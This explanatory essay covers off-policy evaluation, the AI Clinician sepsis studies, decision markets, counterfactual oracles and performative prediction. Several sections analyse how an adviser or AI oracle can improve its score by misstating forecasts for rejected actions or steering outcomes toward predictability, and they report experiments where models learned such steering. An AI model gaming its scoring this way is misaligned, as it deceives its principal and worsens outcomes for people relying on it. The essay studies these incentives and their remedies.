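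More records of the same kind would not narrow the range. Records from a million patients would give a precise figure for people with strong hearts but would still include nobody with a weak heart who had received a large amount of fluid.

### What the doctors saw and did not write down

The second condition is that there are no hidden common causes, meaning unrecorded facts that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. The surrogate index also depends on this condition. A randomised experiment guarantees it, but hospitals and courts make few of their decisions at random.

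Records can make a helpful drug look harmful when they omit something doctors used to choose the treatment. In a hypothetical group of patients, half look grey and exhausted, which doctors notice but don't record. The drug raises survival from 40% to 50% in the grey patients and from 80% to 90% in the others. Doctors give it to 80% of the grey patients and 20% of the others, so recorded survival is 58% with the drug and 72% without it.

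| | Number with the drug | Survivors | Number without the drug | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patients | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Other patients | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All, as recorded | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

A researcher would estimate from the bottom row that 58% of patients would survive if everyone got the drug and 72% if nobody did, and so would recommend withholding it. The true figures are 70% and 60%, and the drug helps every group.

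Half the patients received each treatment, so overlap is excellent here, but a doubly robust estimate would be just as wrong. Its outcome model would predict 58% and 72% because those are the frequencies in the records, and its weights would be wrong for the same reason. Researchers can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result, but they can't tell from the records whether such a cause exists.

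### The curse of horizon

The number of decisions in a sequence is its horizon. Importance sampling becomes unreliable as the horizon grows. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) called this problem the "curse of horizon" and showed how to avoid it in some cases.

Their example involves places arranged in a circle, which could be rooms that a cleaning robot visits, moving to a neighbouring room at every step. The robot goes clockwise 80% of the time under the old policy and anticlockwise 80% of the time under the new one. In a recorded run of 20 anticlockwise moves, each move has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the whole run gets a weight of 4²⁰, more than a trillion.

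But in the long run the robot visits every room equally often under both policies. If the reward depends only on the room and the direction of the next move, the researcher can ignore how the robot got there and treat each move as a separate record, with a weight of 4 if it was anticlockwise and a quarter if it was clockwise. If the two policies visited some rooms at different rates, she would also have to multiply each weight by the ratio of the two rates for that room, which Liu and colleagues showed how to estimate.

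This works only if the process is Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The process must also stay the same over time, so that the same action in the same state has the same chance of each result at step 300 as at step 3.

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out the best accuracy that any well-behaved method could achieve. In an unchanging Markovian process with overlap, a researcher can evaluate even a policy very different from the recorded one, in principle from a single long record. The average squared error shrinks as the total number of steps grows, so 1,000 records of 50 steps each count as 50,000 cases.

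Evaluating a new policy is much harder if the process changes over time or depends on its history. Then 1,000 records count as only 1,000 cases, however long the records are. If the process also has no fixed end, researchers can rely on an evaluation only if the new policy is close to the old one.

How close the new policy has to be to the old one depends on how much the researcher cares about later results. Suppose each step counts 5% less than the one before, and the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin. If history can matter in any way and every step involves some luck, Kallus and Uehara's formula limits the new policy to taking the first action about 66% of the time. The researcher can evaluate a policy that takes it 60% of the time, but the formula gives an infinite error for one that takes it 70% of the time. The limit is less strict for a process that changes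 over time but is still Markovian, although evaluation can fail there too.

If the state is only a few recorded measurements, a patient's illness is unlikely to be Markovian, because what happens next also depends on how long the patient has been ill and which treatments have already failed. A researcher can make any process Markovian by including the whole history in the state, but then hardly any two patients are in the same state, so there are too few examples of each.

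Rare actions are a problem even in an unchanging Markovian process. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied the simple counting model described earlier. They showed that the length of the sequence hardly affects its accuracy, but that the rarest combination of state and action does. If K is the number of recorded sequences and d is the probability of the rarest combination, the guaranteed error is roughly

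√(1 / (K × d)),

where the total reward runs from 0 to 1. With 100,000 sequences and a rarest combination that has a probability of 1%, the error is about 0.03. If the probability is one in 10,000, the error is about 0.3, which is too large to be useful for most decisions.

### Evaluating small changes

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by evaluating a small change to current practice instead of an entirely new policy. *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Uehara, 2020) analysed two kinds of change.

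One kind of new policy multiplies the odds of an action. If doctors give a drug to 20% of patients in a given condition, multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises this to 27%. If they never give it, the new policy never gives it either, so overlap can't fail. The other kind shifts what people already do by a small amount, such as a programme that asks elderly people to exercise for ten minutes a week more than they do now. People are more likely to follow such a programme than one that sets the same target for everybody.

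The next table shows how the size of the policy change affects how informative the old records are. A hospital has 100,000 records, made under an old policy of choosing between two treatments by a fair coin toss at every decision. Each entry gives the approximate number of records made under the new policy that would be as informative as the old records analyzed with importance sampling.

| How often the new policy chooses the first treatment | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
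|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 55% | 90,500 | 82,000 |
| 60% | 67,600 | 45,600 |
| 75% | 10,700 | 1,150 |
| 90% | 710 | 5 |
| 100% | 98 | Fewer than 1 |

Even raising the chance of choosing an action from 50% to 60% at each decision loses more than half the information in the records over 20 decisions. Better methods can slow this loss in a Markovian process, but Kallus and Uehara point out that the curse of horizon returns if history matters, even for policies like this one.

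Small changes usually bring small gains. A hospital could make larger changes gradually by adopting one that looks good, collecting new records under it, and using those to evaluate the next. This takes time, and the hospital can reach a very different policy only if every step towards it looks like an improvement. Suppose a new treatment works only when doctors greatly increase one dose and greatly reduce another. Adjusting both doses slightly might harm patients, and the hospital would reasonably reverse the change.

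### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but disagree about the best doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that learned from hospital records a policy for choosing these doses.

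The records covered about 100,000 intensive-care patients, according to Wighton's announcement for Imperial College London, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. Komorowski and his colleagues sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the possible doses into 25 combinations, with a new decision every four hours. They scored survival for 90 days as +100 and death as −100, then calculated which treatment in each state had the highest expected score.

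They made two main claims. The first was that the AI's treatments had, on average, a reliably higher value than the doctors'. They estimated this from the records of patients the doctors had treated, since the AI had treated no patients. The second was that, in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the AI's.

The second claim could be true even if the policy's advice is worthless. Doctors give very large doses of vasopressors mainly to patients who are getting worse on smaller ones. If a policy rarely recommends such doses, the patients whose treatment differs most from its advice will tend to be the sickest, so more of them will die. The same pattern might well appear for a rule that recommended no vasopressors for anyone.

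The first claim depends on overlap. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, a later study of the same problem, found that doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time and gave no treatment about 25% of the time. All the AI policies in that study chose no treatment less often than the doctors did. The AI Clinician's records covered up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 decisions. If doctors avoided vasopressors 85% of the time and each decision were independent, a policy of never giving them would match about 5% of 18-decision records, while a policy of always giving them would match essentially none. Real decisions are not independent, because a patient on vasopressors tends to stay on them, but the records still contain far more evidence about sparing use than about heavy use.

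Omer Gottesman and colleagues raised these problems in 2019 in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. They asked whether an AI had access to all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, and how many records were left for evaluating it once researchers excluded those in which the doctors' decisions did not match the AI's. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, co-wrote the paper. Kallus and Uehara cite it in saying that vanishing overlap is one of the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning in medicine.

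In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) instead examined the treatments that the system recommended for individual patients. A doctor can sometimes see that a recommendation is dangerous without knowing what would have happened to the patient. A month later, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) published further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

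The size of the promised benefit is another reason for caution. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that models of this kind could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressors than patients had received. In the CLOVERS trial, published in 2023, researchers randomly assigned 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure to receive either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before they could go home. The trial did not test the AI Clinician, which adjusts its doses to each patient, but the results give little reason to expect that a general shift in the same direction would prevent more than half of deaths.

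Later studies still rely on old records. In 2025 Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a rule for starting vasopressin, a vasopressor that doctors often add when the first one is not enough. The rule would have given it to 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, they found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' treatment was similar to what the rule recommended. That is encouraging, but the adjustment could not account for anything the doctors noticed but did not record.

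*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes an experiment in which 24 intensive-care clinicians saw an AI's recommendations for treating sepsis in real patient cases. They often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. It was hard to tell whether the clinicians or the AI was right, because sepsis is so complex that a treatment's effect on an individual patient is "largely unknowable".

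*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares the estimated value of an AI's recommendations with that of the original doctors' treatments, but the researchers judged the participating physicians' choices by experts' ratings of the possible dose combinations. These ratings are a sensible way to catch bad advice, but they measure agreement with the experts, so they would count against an AI that found a better treatment than the experts knew about.

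### Actions nobody has tried

Overlap is even harder to achieve with a language-model agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by writing text and commands, because one of its actions can be a message of 1,000 words. Suppose a company has records from an old agent, and a new agent would choose the same next word 99% of the time. The new agent would write exactly the same 1,000-word message only about once in 23,000 cases. The company could get plenty of matching records by grouping together all the messages that do the same thing, such as approving a refund, but it would have to assume that the wording doesn't affect how customers respond.

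A bigger difficulty arises when an agent does something with no close match in the records. Suppose a hospital is considering letting one of two AI systems take over its treatment of sepsis. One would change a few doses slightly, and the hospital could use its 100,000 patient records to estimate whether this would help. The other would use a combination of drugs that no doctor has ever given. The combination might save thousands of lives, and the chance of such discoveries might be the hospital's main reason to want a system more capable than its doctors. But none of the 100,000 patients received the combination, so any estimate of how many would have survived with it has to come from a theory of how the drugs work.

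## Why honest advice about actions needs some random choices, 2010 to today

A hospital with no records of a treatment can still ask an adviser, human or machine, what the treatment would do. The adviser forecasts the result of each available action, and the hospital takes the action with the best forecast. The hospital, as the decision maker, is what economists call the principal. It can compare the forecast for the action it takes with what happens, but it never learns whether the forecasts for the rejected actions were right. An adviser who wants a good score can therefore misstate those forecasts without being caught.

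### A lie that nobody can test

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 50% and action B with probability 10%. Only the adviser knows these probabilities. The principal always takes the action with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast, using the Brier score. If the adviser had no influence over the choice, honest forecasts would earn the best expected score.

An honest adviser forecasts a 50% chance of success for action A and 10% for action B. The principal takes A, and the adviser expects a loss of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the adviser instead forecasts 0% for A and 10% for B, the principal takes B, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie lowers the adviser's expected loss but cuts the principal's chance of success from 50% to 10%.

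A longer record would not expose the lie. After 1,000 such decisions, B would have succeeded about 100 times, as the adviser forecast. The dishonest adviser would look perfectly calibrated and have a much better average score than an honest one, and none of the 1,000 results would contradict the forecasts for A.

The adviser in this example favors B only because B nearly always fails, which makes its outcome easier to predict than A's. An action that was certain to fail would give the adviser an even better score.

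In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a principal who consults one adviser and always takes the action with the best forecast. They proved that no scoring rule can guarantee that the principal takes the best action if the rule treats all outcomes alike, rewarding accuracy whether the result is good or bad.

### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed in 1999 that principals consult many advisers at once through a decision market. In a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as a forecast. A decision market has one prediction market for each possible action. The principal looks at the forecasts, takes one action, and cancels all trades on the other actions.

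Many such markets pay each participant for improving on the previous forecast, which gives them another reason to lie. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

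If she says so, the company chooses wind and cancels her solar trade, so she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Her lie leaves the company with a 33% chance of profit instead of 40%.

### Dividing the score by the probability

In 2011 Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision market can make truthful reporting uniquely best for each participant if and only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are. They call this condition full support. The theorem applies to one report at a time, so a participant who trades repeatedly might still mislead the others early on and profit from their mistakes later.

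To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the principal will certainly not take A. One expert believes A would succeed half the time, another believes it would succeed one time in five, and they agree about everything else. Since A won't happen, any given report earns both experts the same expected score. If the first expert's true report earns at least as much as the second's, the second expert loses nothing by copying it, and the same holds in reverse. So no formula can make both experts strictly prefer the truth.

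When every action does have some chance, the principal can restore honesty by dividing the score by the probability of the action taken. Let d(a) be the probability of taking action a, and s(a) the expected ordinary score for the forecast about it. The adviser's expected score is

Σ d(a) × [s(a) / d(a)] = Σ s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same total score as if the principal could take every action and score every forecast. The adviser therefore no longer gains by changing the principal's choice. Researchers use the same kind of weighting when they evaluate a new policy from old records.

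Suppose the principal now takes the action with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. If each loss is divided by the probability of the action taken, an honest adviser expects a loss of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. An adviser who calls A hopeless expects 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59, because the principal sometimes takes A and it often succeeds. Random choice alone would not be enough, because without the division the honest adviser would expect a loss of about 0.24 and the dishonest one about 0.11.

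With honest advice, the random choices lower the principal's chance of success from 50% to 48% (0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 10%). The principal can reduce this loss by taking B less often, but the adviser's score then depends more heavily on a few rare cases.

| Chance of taking B | Successes lost per 1,000 decisions | Average number of decisions per test of B | Adviser's loss if the principal takes B and it succeeds |
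|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 20 | 16.2 |
| 1% | 4 | 100 | 81 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 1,000 | 810 |

Chen and colleagues proved that the largest possible payment grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, showed how traders could cover their losses in advance by buying securities that normally pay $1 but pay $20 if the principal takes an action that had a 5% chance of being chosen. The traders could never owe more than they had already paid, but the principal would still have to fund the large payouts.

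A principal's promise to make some choices at random is also hard to believe. A manager using such a market to choose between two software developers must sometimes hire the one everybody expects to be slower, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". If the advisers suspect that the manager will ignore an inconvenient random draw, they again have a reason to lie. Some actions are also too harmful to take even occasionally. If a treatment would kill half the patients who received it, a hospital that gave it to 5% of 1,000 patients to keep its advisers honest would kill about 25 people.

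### Causes or correlations

A decision market can mislead the principal even when every trader is honest. Suppose a company's board will dismiss the chief executive only if a confidential audit finds serious trouble. The traders know this rule but not the audit's result.

| Audit result | Chance | Share value if the chief executive stays | Share value if the chief executive goes |
|---|---|---|---|
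| No trouble | 80% | $100 | $105 |
| Trouble | 20% | $50 | $60 |

A new chief executive would help in both cases, but the board will dismiss the old one only in the bad case. Accurate traders therefore value the shares at $60 if the chief executive goes and $100 if the chief executive stays. These prices wrongly suggest that dismissal would cost shareholders $40 a share. If the board decided by coin toss instead, the prices would be $96 with dismissal and $90 without, correctly showing that dismissal would gain shareholders an average of $6 a share.

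In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that futarchy, Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets, is flawed because the prices measure what tends to accompany a decision, not what the decision causes. Dynomight considered random choice the reliable fix. Hanson replied that the flaw was minor, because it arises when decision-makers know something that traders don't. He argued that letting insiders trade and deciding as soon as the prices are in should remove most of it.

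Hanson's remedy would help here if the auditors could trade. But it is hard to be sure that traders know everything that will influence a decision, especially when outsiders can't see the decision-maker's reasons. And once the traders knew that the audit had found trouble, they would also know that the board was about to cancel every trade about keeping the chief executive, so they would have little reason to price those trades accurately.

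### Paying for results

A principal who only wants a good choice can pay the adviser a share of the result instead of rewarding accuracy. If success is worth $1 million and the adviser gets 1% of it, recommending A earns the adviser $5,000 on average and recommending B earns $1,000. The adviser therefore recommends A, and the principal can follow that recommendation every time.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, worked out what else the principal can learn this way. In a simple version of their method, the adviser recommends an action and states its chance of success, m. The adviser then receives m shares, each worth 1 if the action succeeds, and pays m²/2 for them. If the true chance is p, the expected profit is

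mp − m²/2.

This is largest, at p²/2, when m equals p. The adviser therefore expects 0.125 from recommending A and 0.005 from recommending B, and does best by recommending A and honestly giving its chance as 50%.

The principal learns nothing about B except that the adviser thinks it is no better than A. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the principal also learns less about A. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the principal can give the adviser a strict reason to reveal the expected value of the recommended action, but nothing more about its possible outcomes. A project that always earns $1 million has the same expected value as one that is equally likely to earn $3 million or lose $1 million, so the payments give the adviser no reason to reveal which kind it is. If the principal paid extra for an accurate account of the risks, the adviser would again prefer actions whose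 results were easy to predict.

The principal also needs to score how good each outcome is and pay the adviser according to that score. This is easy for a company that cares about profit. A government would find it much harder to write down everything it wants from a reform, and an adviser would gain nothing by protecting whatever the government left out.

### Replacing the random choice

A principal can also score advisers on something that does not depend on its decision. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, consider a company that has developed two products and can make only one. Suppose the company has run a small, secret test of each. It asks its advisers to forecast the test results, scores the forecasts, and then chooses a product. Because it tested both products, it can score the forecasts for both, whichever one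 it makes.

In their simulations, the signal that represents this test is positive two thirds of the time for a product that would succeed and one third of the time for one that would fail. An adviser who gives a product a 10% chance of success should therefore forecast a positive test with probability 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/3, or about 37%, and the company can calculate the 10% from that forecast.

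The test is a surrogate outcome, so an adviser earns nothing for knowing about a fault that the test can't detect, such as a part that will wear out after five years. The company must also keep the results secret from the advisers until they have made their forecasts.

In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021) found a different substitute for random choice in small loans. A lender asks people in a community how likely their neighbours are to repay, but can observe repayment only by those who get a loan. The lender follows a fixed rule, but everyone reports at the same time, so as far as each person can tell, any neighbour might get a loan. This gives people a strict reason to be honest only while they are unsure about one another's reports. If everyone knows that the lender will refuse a certain borrower, they again have no strict reason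 to be honest about him.

### Advisers who compete

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, showed that competition between advisers can also lead the principal to choose the best action. With two advisers, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so the scores add up to zero. The principal believes the more favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best.

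Suppose both advisers know that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 10%. If both say A has no chance, the principal takes B and both score zero. But either adviser can do better by telling the truth about A. The principal then takes A, and the honest adviser expects a loss of 0.25 while the other expects 0.50, which puts the honest one 0.25 ahead. An adviser who exaggerates B's chance to 90% does even worse, with an expected loss of 0.73 against an honest rival's 0.09. Neither adviser gains by steering the principal towards a predictable action, because the other can predict it just as well.

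Hudson proved that whenever neither adviser can gain by changing its report, the principal takes the best action and has an honest forecast for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this. The advisers have no strict incentive to be honest about the rejected actions, although a big enough lie about one of them would let the other adviser gain. If the principal also wants to create a strict incentive for honesty about some of the rejected actions, it can choose at random among only the actions it would be willing to take.

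The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. An adviser who knew much more than its rival about B, but no more about A, would expect to win points if the principal took B, so it might have a reason to make A look bad. Hudson's experiments are somewhat reassuring because they included models whose forecasts differed. The models forecast the results of eight possible actions in a small artificial environment. With ordinary scoring, they learned to steer the simulated principal towards predictable actions. They forecast the chosen actions more accurately but were less accurate across all eight, and the principal's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, the principal's results kept improving.

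Hudson's proof also assumes that advisers care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a private hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor uses the hall. The forecast can't affect the rain, but the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of it.

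If the kickback is $500, the mayor can remove the temptation by paying the forecaster an extra $500 whenever she chooses the park, but she has to know about the kickback. When the decision maker is unsure about an adviser's interests, Boutilier could only set limits on how much the adviser would lie. Competition might not help either, because two forecasters with the same kickback could both exaggerate the rain and their scores would still cancel out.

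### Scoring a forecast that changes its own outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts even when nobody is choosing from a list of actions, as with Merton's bank. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied whether scoring can keep such forecasts honest. They define an honest forecast as one that matches what the forecaster believes will happen once people have heard it.

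Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance p of a run on a bank, and the chance then becomes

f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p.

The only honest forecast is 60%, since 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the newspaper publishes 80% instead, the chance of failure rises to 68%, and the expected loss falls to (0.80 − 0.68)² + 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.232, the lowest possible. The 80% forecast is 12 points too high, but it scores better because publishing it moves the bank's failure closer to certain, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

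Oesterheld and colleagues found that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, whichever smooth proper scoring rule the principal uses.

When there are only two outcomes, such as a run or no run, the principal can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as it likes if it knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the formulas that do this reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. The forecaster might stand to win millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every such formula has this imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the principal demands more accuracy.

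With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and Brier scoring, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. A forecast that is 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another has about the same error.

A developer can avoid rewarding an AI for its influence by changing how the AI learns. At each step, the AI adjusts its forecast to fit the results of the last one, and treats those results as if its forecast had no effect on them. This is how the pollster found a correct forecast by trial and error, and it works only if people don't react too strongly to the forecasts. If there are several honest forecasts, the one the AI settles on depends on where it started, so it has no incentive to pick the most predictable. But the method doesn't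 favour the forecast that is best for the bank's depositors either.

### The oracle whose answer is sometimes hidden

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to stop an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, from gaining anything from its influence. The oracle writes down its answer, and a random draw then determines whether anyone may read it. Most of the time people read the answer, and it receives no score. Occasionally the answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened.

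The oracle can earn a good score only by predicting what happens when nobody reads its answer. Since the answer can't affect that outcome, the oracle again does best under an ordinary proper scoring rule by reporting honestly. This setup amounts to a random choice between two actions, publishing the answer and withholding it, with the oracle forecasting the result of withholding it.

This method suits questions that come up often, whose answers can be checked soon, and where withholding an answer does little harm. For example, an investor who asks every week for the next week's price of a widely traded share could do without the answer one week in twenty.

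The oracle doesn't suit readers who want to know what will happen after they read its answer. It makes what Grunberg and Modigliani called a private prediction, which may turn out to be wrong once published.

Hiding the answer can also be dangerous. The counterfactual oracle could honestly estimate the chance that a flood will kill someone if the authorities issue no warning based on its forecast. Nobody could score that forecast when everyone left the town. To score it, the authorities would have to keep it from the residents before some real floods. For questions about the distant future, they would have to keep some answers hidden for decades.

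The oracle also cannot help much with actions that people would take only on its advice, such as a hospital's first use of an untried combination of drugs. Whenever the device hid the answer, the doctors would use their usual treatments, so the hospital would have no result from the combination to compare with the forecast.

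## Predictions that stay accurate while doing harm, 2020 to 2026

People who use a counterfactual oracle go without some of its answers so that they can score it on outcomes it did not affect. Organisations that use prediction models rarely do this. For example, a bank's model scores every loan applicant, the bank charges risky applicants more interest, and the higher payments push some of them into default. The bank later retrains the model on the results, including the defaults that the model's scores helped to cause.

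Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, which they call performative. Until then, machine learning theory had mostly assumed that predictions cannot change the source of the data, just as a forecast cannot change the weather.

### Stable and optimal models

Let f be a model that turns facts about a person into a prediction. The 2020 paper introduces a distribution map, written D(f), which stands for the people and outcomes that result when an organisation uses f. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

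PR(f) = average loss of f on D(f).

Because f appears twice, there are two ways for a model to be best. A model is stable if no other model g would do better on the data that f produces:

loss of f on D(f) ≤ loss of g on D(f), for every g.

A model is optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would itself produce:

loss of f on D(f) ≤ loss of g on D(g), for every g.

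For weather forecasts, D(f) is the same whatever f is, so the two definitions agree. They can differ when predictions influence what they predict. Suppose a video site predicts how likely each visitor is to click on a new episode of a series. If the site treated everyone alike, 70% of the series' fans and 30% of other visitors would click. But it displays the episode more prominently to people it expects to click. A person's chance of clicking rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the prediction is above 50%, and falls by 0.2 points for each point it is below.

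| Model | Prediction for fans | Fans who click | Prediction for others | Others who click | Performative risk (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 70% | 74% | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The site starts with the model trained on old data, and 74% of fans click. It retrains the model to predict 74%, and 74.8% click. With more retraining, the prediction soon settles at 75%. The model is then stable, meaning that further retraining will not change it.

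The optimal model predicts too many clicks by fans and too few by others. It still gets a better score, because its predictions make fans more likely to click and others less likely, which makes both groups easier to predict. The newspaper in an earlier example gained in the same way by exaggerating the chance of a bank run.

Retraining misses the optimal model because it compares all candidates on data that the current model produced. On the stable model's data, 75% of fans click, so a prediction of 83% scores 0.194 and looks worse than the stable model's 0.188. The site would have to use the other model to discover its better score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. An organisation can check whether its model is stable by collecting current data and refitting, but those data generally don't show how any other model would perform once people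 acted on it.

They also divide the performative risk of a new model g, when f is in use now, into two parts:

PR(g) = loss of g on D(f) + [loss of g on D(g) − loss of g on D(f)].

An organisation can reduce the first part by learning more about people as they are, and the part in brackets by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Moving from the stable to the optimal model raises the first part by 0.007, but steering lowers the part in brackets by 0.011. The calculation does not measure whether viewers are glad to have watched the episode.

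In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most

(εβ/γ)ᵏ × the distance at the start.

ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and γ how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Retraining converges if εβ/γ is less than 1. In the video example, each round of retraining leaves a fifth of the previous error. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge.

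Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, as they are on the video site. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that in general a stable model can be far from optimal. It also gave conditions under which an organisation can search for the optimal model efficiently. This search aims for the lowest prediction error, so it uses steering wherever that reduces the error.

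### Calibrated forecasts with the worst possible score

The 1954 proof that a public forecast can be correct assumed that people's response is continuous. In 2025 Perdomo proved that forecasters can efficiently find calibrated predictions even if the response jumps. Such jumps can occur in schools, for example, where counsellors may give extra attention only to pupils whose scores fall below a cut-off.

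His standard is stricter than ordinary calibration. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a person, p the prediction and y the outcome. A test is a function c(x, p), and a predictor passes it if the average of

c(x, p) × (y − p)

is close to zero. If c is always 1, the average prediction must match the average outcome. If c is 1 for people over 60 and 0 for everyone else, the two must match among people over 60. Researchers can choose many such tests at once.

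One method that meets this standard keeps a record of past errors. Before each prediction, it checks how far earlier predictions missed in similar cases. If predictions near 40% were too low for similar people, it moves higher, and it settles on a number at which the past errors balance. The final predictor picks at random one of the rules the method used along the way. Its error on the tests shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so 100 times as many cases cut it to about a tenth.

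Perdomo then showed that such a predictor can have the worst possible performative risk. Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run in each of 1,000 towns, and depositors' responses make the true chance in each town equal the published one.

| Published chance | Expected number of runs | Calibrated? | Performative risk (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 50% | 500 | Yes | 0.25 |
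| 100% | 1,000 | Yes | 0 |

If the newspaper publishes 50%, every bank has a 50% chance of failing. A statistician could divide the towns by size, region or the state of the banks' books and would find no group in which the forecast was wrong. The forecast passes every such test, yet it does not help identify which banks will fail, and its score is the worst any forecast could get here. As Perdomo observes, someone who saw only these data might believe that the predictor had not influenced the outcomes.

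In this example the newspaper could just as well have published 0%. In Perdomo's own example, the forecaster ends up at the worst answer. The chance of the event is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point lower if it is above 50%. A forecaster who says 20% sees the event happen 21% of the time, raises the forecast to 21%, sees 22%, and keeps raising it until it reaches 50%. A random mixture of 50% and very slightly more then passes, to within any error one likes, every test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Its Brier score (lower is better) is about 0.25. A forecaster who always said 0% or always said 100% would be slightly miscalibrated but score about 0.01.

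Performative risk depends only on accuracy, so it is the same for the forecast of 0%, which saves every bank, and the forecast of 100%, which destroys them all. Perdomo notes that a developer can instead use a loss that rewards good outcomes. The forecast is then a decision about which outcome to bring about.

### Medical models that harm patients

Hospitals use models to predict how patients will fare, and doctors use the predictions to choose treatments. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model can lower survival while its measured accuracy improves.

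In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer to relieve symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital wants to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on old records, from when everyone received radiotherapy, to predict whether patients will survive six months based on how fast their tumours grow. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients who benefited from it.

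The following numbers are invented. The model predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones, and the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
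| All survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
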